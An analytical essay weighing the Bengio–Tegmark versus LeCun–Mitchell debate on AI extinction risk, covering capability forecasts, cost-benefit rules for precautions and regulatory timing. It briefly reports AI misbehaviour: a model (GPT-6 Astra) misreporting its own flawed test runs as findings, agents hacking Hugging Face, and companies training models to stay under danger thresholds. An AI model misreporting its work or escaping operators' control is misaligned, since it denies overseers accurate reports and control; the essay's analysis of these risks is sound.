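People had already begun to hand over power to AI in a small way. Users were letting Auto-GPT act on the internet by itself, and someone had made a version called Chaos-GPT and told it, as a joke, to destroy humanity. Chaos-GPT was far too weak to do any harm, but Mitchell's argument requires everyone with access to be sensible, so a few people who aren't would be enough for Bengio's.

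Mitchell has continued to look for gaps in what AI understands. At a public lecture in Princeton, she described asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant in it. It returned a picture with an elephant and a message that there was none. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* (Narayanan and Mitchell), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that a separate program made the picture and the chatbot had no access to it. Engineers could fix that fault by giving the chatbot access to the picture, so the example is weak evidence of a deep lack of common sense.

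In Seoul, LeCun made the broader claim that AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. These are large exceptions, because AI researchers spend much of their time on both, and a machine that is good at them could help to build its successor.

### Resilience and distraction

Mitchell found the malicious user the only plausible scenario of those Griffiths put to her, but she did not think it was existential. She argued that a terrorist group could carry out a devastating attack with or without AI, since information about making weapons is already online. The group would also have to get past many layers of institutions and technology. She accepted that complex societies are fragile in some ways, but thought these layers protected them against sudden shocks.

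Bengio answered that societies developed their defences against other people, and that nobody knows how well those defences would work against something more intelligent. In his formula, the disagreement is about PD, the probability that existing defences are enough. If greater resilience raised PD from 0.7 to 0.99 in the earlier example, with everything else unchanged, the risk would fall from 4.2% to 0.14%.

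Resilience would have to be almost perfect to make the risk negligible by itself. LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* and its comments. To bring the risk that low with the other values from the example, the defences could fail only about once in 14 million attacks. LeCun and Mitchell would also dispute those other values, so they don't have to assume defences that good, but they can't show that the risk is negligible from resilience alone.

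Finally, Mitchell objected that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI is already causing or soon could, such as disinformation, bias and lost jobs. She said it might also lead governments to restrict AI that would help science, health care and education.

Bengio called the worry about present harms "a very important point", but he didn't think people had to choose between addressing those harms and preventing extinction. He wrote that nobody ignores future sea-level rise just because climate change is already causing droughts. He thought the publicity about extinction had sped up political work on AI regulation, which would also help with present harms. Both kinds of harm call for much the same oversight, including audits and tests for potential harm. He also thought most AI applications were beneficial and posed no catastrophic risk, so governments could encourage those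 while restricting the most powerful general systems.

The overlap is only partial. An auditor can check a system for both bias and dangerous abilities, but a network of secure laboratories to defend against rogue AI would do little for someone turned down for a job by a biased program. Money and political attention are limited, so some of Bengio's proposals would compete with work on present harms. Whether to fund them depends on how large the existential risk is. The distraction argument therefore can't show that the risk is small, because it is persuasive only to people who already think so.

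### If human-level AI were near

If everyone agreed that human-level AI would arrive within five years, Mitchell's argument from failed predictions would no longer matter. Neither would much of her case about evidence, since she was mainly disputing that such AI was coming in the foreseeable future. The distraction argument would be weaker too, although badly designed restrictions would still deprive people of some of AI's benefits. LeCun's turbojet argument would lose most of its force, because engineers that close to building the machine would probably know roughly how it would work.

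Several other replies would still be available if the machine were to arrive soon. Engineers could still build it in stages and refuse to go further if it proved unsafe. This requires progress to be slow enough for testing, which is a separate question from when the machine arrives. Mitchell could still argue that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant and that society could withstand an attack. Those two arguments would matter more than they do now, because people would soon be relying on them.

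LeCun's safe design would help only if the AI that arrived were the kind he wants to build. He told Griffiths that LLMs would still be intrinsically unsafe if making them bigger produced human-level intelligence. He did not believe it would, and he expected better systems to replace LLMs within five years. His confidence in safe AI therefore depends less on when human-level AI arrives than on whether it is an LLM.

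## Whether uncertainty about timing justifies acting early

Three and a half years after the debate, most of the forecasts can't be settled yet. Bengio's range for superhuman AI begins in mid-2028, and LeCun's prediction that LLMs would "disappear" within five years runs until June 2028. There is already a good deal of evidence about which way things are going, though, and Bengio's argument may depend less on the dates than it seemed to in the debate.

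### How the forecasts have fared

LeCun told The Hub that more controllable systems, perhaps able to reason and plan, would replace LLMs. His prediction looks wrong so far. LLMs are still the main product of the leading AI companies, and they have become much better at reasoning. Much of the gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which works well there because a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Bengio had expected roughly this route in the FAQ.

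LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end in July 2026, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), and his company is trying to build a replacement. In Seoul that October, he repeated that progress would be gradual, according to Park.

Mitchell's view is hard to judge because she gave no date. She predicted that AI would not replace people in every part of life, and so far it has not, but Bengio's range also allowed for that. Only the shortest forecast, the two years that Tegmark mentioned, has clearly failed, since that period ended in June 2025.

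The best-known measure of progress since then comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, models would complete tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, half the time by the autumn of 2028, which is just inside Bengio's range.

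The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to distrust the older part of the trend more than the recent part, since the best models' horizons are now well past 30 minutes.

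Other tests published that autumn showed weaker results. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded them as it would grade its staff. In October the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a discovery about those models.

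*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met its staff standard on any task. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, compared with 65% for its predecessor in October. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

The two sets of results are fairly consistent. METR's horizon comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers, whereas Epoch's tasks require judgment, and METR also found AI weaker at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations AI models designed for them to be useful, though the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. AI is also improving on a benchmark of real freelance projects. The share it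 completed to a standard a client would accept rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Forecast dates depend on how much weaker AI is in real-world use than METR's trend suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of that trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, real-world horizons would lag the extrapolations by only about a year and a half, assuming one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the delay could be many years.

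An earlier METR study, however, suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner. He was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold it back.

Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. Early in 2026, one guessed that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and the forecaster wrote, "i underestimated ai capabilities again". The horizon was 27 hours in November, so the original guess was quite close, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

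AI researchers as a group expected a longer wait. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, before any of the results above. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. The 10% figure matters more to Bengio's argument, because people who think AI will probably take decades can still believe there is a real chance it will arrive early.

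### Whether the argument needs short timelines

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with the resolution, complained that all four speakers kept drifting into arguments about timelines. He thought Bengio had come close to conceding that nobody needs to worry about AI unless it might arrive within 20 years. Byrnes strongly disagreed, pointing out that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2123, everyone would call it an existential threat.

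Bengio told The Hub that he would be worried "even if it was 20 years into the future", which fits his remark about three years or 30. So, at least in that interview, he did not hold the view Byrnes worried about. But because recent advances had changed his mind, a listener could understandably think his concern depended on short timelines.

Byrnes is right about the resolution, which has no date in it, but his example doesn't show that anyone should act now. If deflecting the asteroid took 20 years, people could wait until about 2090 and still have time to spare. They would have good reason to wait, since by then they would be richer and have better rockets. An early start is necessary when a threat might arrive before the preparations are finished, which is Bengio's point about lead time.

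AI differs from the asteroid because nobody knows when it will arrive. Someone might expect human-level AI in 2060 but give it a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2035. If preparing takes ten years and has not begun, that person faces a one-in-ten chance of being unprepared. The expected date barely affects that risk. To justify waiting, Mitchell would have to show that an early arrival is very unlikely, which is a much stronger claim than that AI is probably far away. Byrnes doubted that anyone could be 99% sure that a breakthrough was more than 30 years off. He noted that deep learning had been an obscure part of the field 30 years earlier.

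He also questioned whether "the foreseeable future" should end so soon. Governments plan infrastructure and climate policy 30 years ahead, and people save for retirement over longer periods. Even if Mitchell's timeline is correct, AI could still fall within the range of ordinary planning.

So the argument can do without short timelines, but not without some chance of them, or else a very long lead time.

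### What uncertainty can justify

A chance of disaster doesn't justify every precaution. A simple rule is that a precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution, r is the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose that L is 1,000 and r is 0.1. A measure that costs 1 is then worthwhile if p is above 1%. One that costs 50 needs p to be above 50%.

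The 4.2% from the earlier example of Bengio's formula easily justifies the cheap measure but not the expensive one. The sceptic's 0.42% is too low to justify either. This suggests that Bengio's argument supports registration and safety testing much more readily than the pause proposed in the open letter, even though he signed it.

The comparison assumes that both measures prevent the same share of the loss, and they might not. The probability at which a measure starts to pay is C ÷ (r × L), so effectiveness matters as much as cost:

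| Measure (illustrative, with L = 1,000) | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Pause that works no better | 50 | 10% | 50% |
| Pause that gives researchers time to solve the problem | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Pause that rival countries ignore | 50 | 2% | Never |

Someone who thinks a pause would work could therefore support one even at a probability well below Bengio's 20%. Anyone who expects rivals to ignore a pause should oppose it, however great the danger. Much of the disagreement over pausing is about how well a pause would work (r), which the speakers discussed far less than dates.

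Uncertainty supports early action less under this rule than Bengio's wording suggests, because being unsure of p doesn't make p larger. Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 2% or 14% should make much the same decision about a precaution as someone who is sure p is 8%. Bengio's uncertainty does rule out setting p near zero, which is enough to justify light precautions but not burdensome ones.

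Uncertainty does make research more valuable. The pause is worthwhile only above 10%, so it isn't worthwhile at the average of 8%. Research might reveal whether the true figure is 2% or 14%. If it is 14%, the pause would prevent losses of 70 at a cost of 50, for a gain of 20. Since there is an even chance of that answer, the research is worth up to 10, which is ten times the cost of the registration scheme. This supports Bengio's view that the right response to an uncertain danger is to study it, provided the answer comes in time.

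The harm from precautions is uncertain too. In the FAQ, Bengio addressed the fear that governments might respond to the threat of extinction with constant surveillance of everyone. He agreed that people must work hard to avoid this, and argued that authoritarian governments would handle AI badly anyway because nobody can check their mistakes. A year later he accepted that slowing down might mean finding a cure for cancer "a bit later". Such delays lead to deaths, which should be counted in C.

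### Pascal's wager

The rule's obvious weakness is that a large enough L will justify anything. If L is a million instead of 1,000, the pause that works no better than registration becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.05%. Pascal used the same reasoning to argue that people should believe in God, because even a slight chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics say that the case for guarding against extinction by AI rests on the same mistake.

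In his FAQ, Bengio answered a milder version of this objection, that people should ignore the risk of extinction because it is so uncertain. He accepted that uncertainty should reduce the weight of a risk, but said that the size of the harm also matters and that many experts thought the chance "far from negligible". In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio (2024) cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction, and wrote that such probabilities "are not Pascal's wager territory". He added that nobody has to treat the loss as infinite, because AI could do unacceptable but finite harm long before that.

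This answers the usual form of the objection well. People insure their houses against dangers much less likely than 5%, and that isn't considered Pascalian. The calculation here needs no infinite values either. With L at 1,000, a 5% chance would justify spending a modest amount, up to 5, on a measure that prevents a tenth of the loss.

The objection can return in another form when some people count all the generations who might ever live as part of the loss. L then becomes so large that a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction looks better than any ordinary good cause, even if p is 5%. The tiny number is now r, and nobody can estimate an r that small or even be sure that the project wouldn't make things worse. Bengio's argument doesn't need to count all those generations. The case for his proposals depends on whether they would make a noticeable difference to people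 now alive and their children.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor raised a more serious objection in 2024. They argued that nobody knows p well enough to use it, because estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but people forecasting AI risk have no past extinctions by AI to count and no comparable theory. They have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events that happen once or never.

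In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey only a year before. When the organisers asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, the answer was 2116, almost 70 years later. The two questions are close to equivalent, so the wording alone seems to have moved the answer by decades.

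Bengio largely agreed about the numbers. He wrote that nobody has quantitative models of future AI like those for the climate. He trusted the 5% only "to some extent", about as much as economists' long-term predictions, and said it was not enough to drive policy by itself. He put more weight on an argument that doesn't depend on an exact figure: people may well build a superintelligent machine, and it may well have dangerous goals, if only because someone gives it such goals.

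That argument makes it unreasonable to put p at zero, but a government can't use it to determine whether p is 1% or 30%, and the table shows how much depends on the difference. Unreliable numbers don't support LeCun's claim that the risk is negligible either, because that claim is also an estimate and he has no better data for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Many of Bengio's cheaper proposals, such as independent audits, meet this standard, but a pause doesn't, because its benefits depend almost entirely on the risk being large. The two sides are therefore closer on what to do first than their views of the probabilities would suggest.

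### Acting early or waiting for warning signs

LeCun's turbojet argument was a case for delaying technical research. A related problem arises with laws. A government that legislates early may choose the wrong rules and find them hard to change, while one that waits may find that the technology has become too entrenched to control. The FAQ mentions this problem under its usual name, the Collingridge dilemma. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting on thin evidence may lead to unnecessary or ineffective measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared.

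The risk of waiting depends on how fast AI is improving. If a government waits for a clear warning and then needs two years to pass a law and set up a regulator, AI would be completing tasks about 100 times as long by the time the regulator opened as when the warning came, at Kinniment and colleagues' rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Even if the doubling time were a year, the tasks would be four times as long. Two years may be optimistic, since Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025 without becoming law.

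AI that does AI research could shorten the warning time further. Bengio argued in 2024 that, for this to happen, a system would only need to match the best human researchers in that one field, since a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies continuously. He thought the step from human-level to superhuman AI might then take only months.

The warning might also be unclear. METR wrote in the title of its report that AI's abilities "are getting harder to measure". Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on tasks without checkable answers to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. People can also disagree about a warning after it arrives. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Bengio's supporters could cite the hack as a case of a machine escaping its operators' control. But LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were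 "totally preventable" and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

Even if uncertainty about timing justifies acting early, some work may be better left until later. In a 2014 essay on when to work on existential risks, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the main reason to wait is that people can see what would help more clearly as a threat gets closer. Someone who had tried to make AI safe in 1990 would probably have studied the wrong kind of AI. But some work is worth more when it comes first. Early effort can change the direction of a field before it becomes fixed, and people who spend the early years learning or recruiting others make later work more productive. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding staff at the end can't make up for a late start.

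Among Bengio's proposals, training safety researchers and starting talks on a treaty belong early. He also suggested building controls into advanced chips so that countries could verify such a treaty. Designing these controls would take years, but only a few companies make the chips, so governments have an unusually good opportunity to influence them. Detailed technical standards can come later. He proposed that legislatures set broad principles and let a regulator adapt the details, so that early laws don't go out of date. The US Federal Aviation Administration does this for aircraft.

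Governments can also prepare a costly measure now and use it only if a warning comes. For instance, a law might require companies to stop training any model that passes a certain test of dangerous abilities. The law would cost little if no model ever passed, and if one did, the two years of legislating would already be over. Choosing the test would be difficult, because a company could dispute the result or train its models to stay just under the limit.

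If early work on AI goes well, its success may be hard to recognise. Byrnes noted that fires seldom spread through whole cities because fire departments and building codes stop them, but an outsider might conclude that fires are not much of a danger. People may look back on AI in much the same way and conclude that LeCun was right not to worry.
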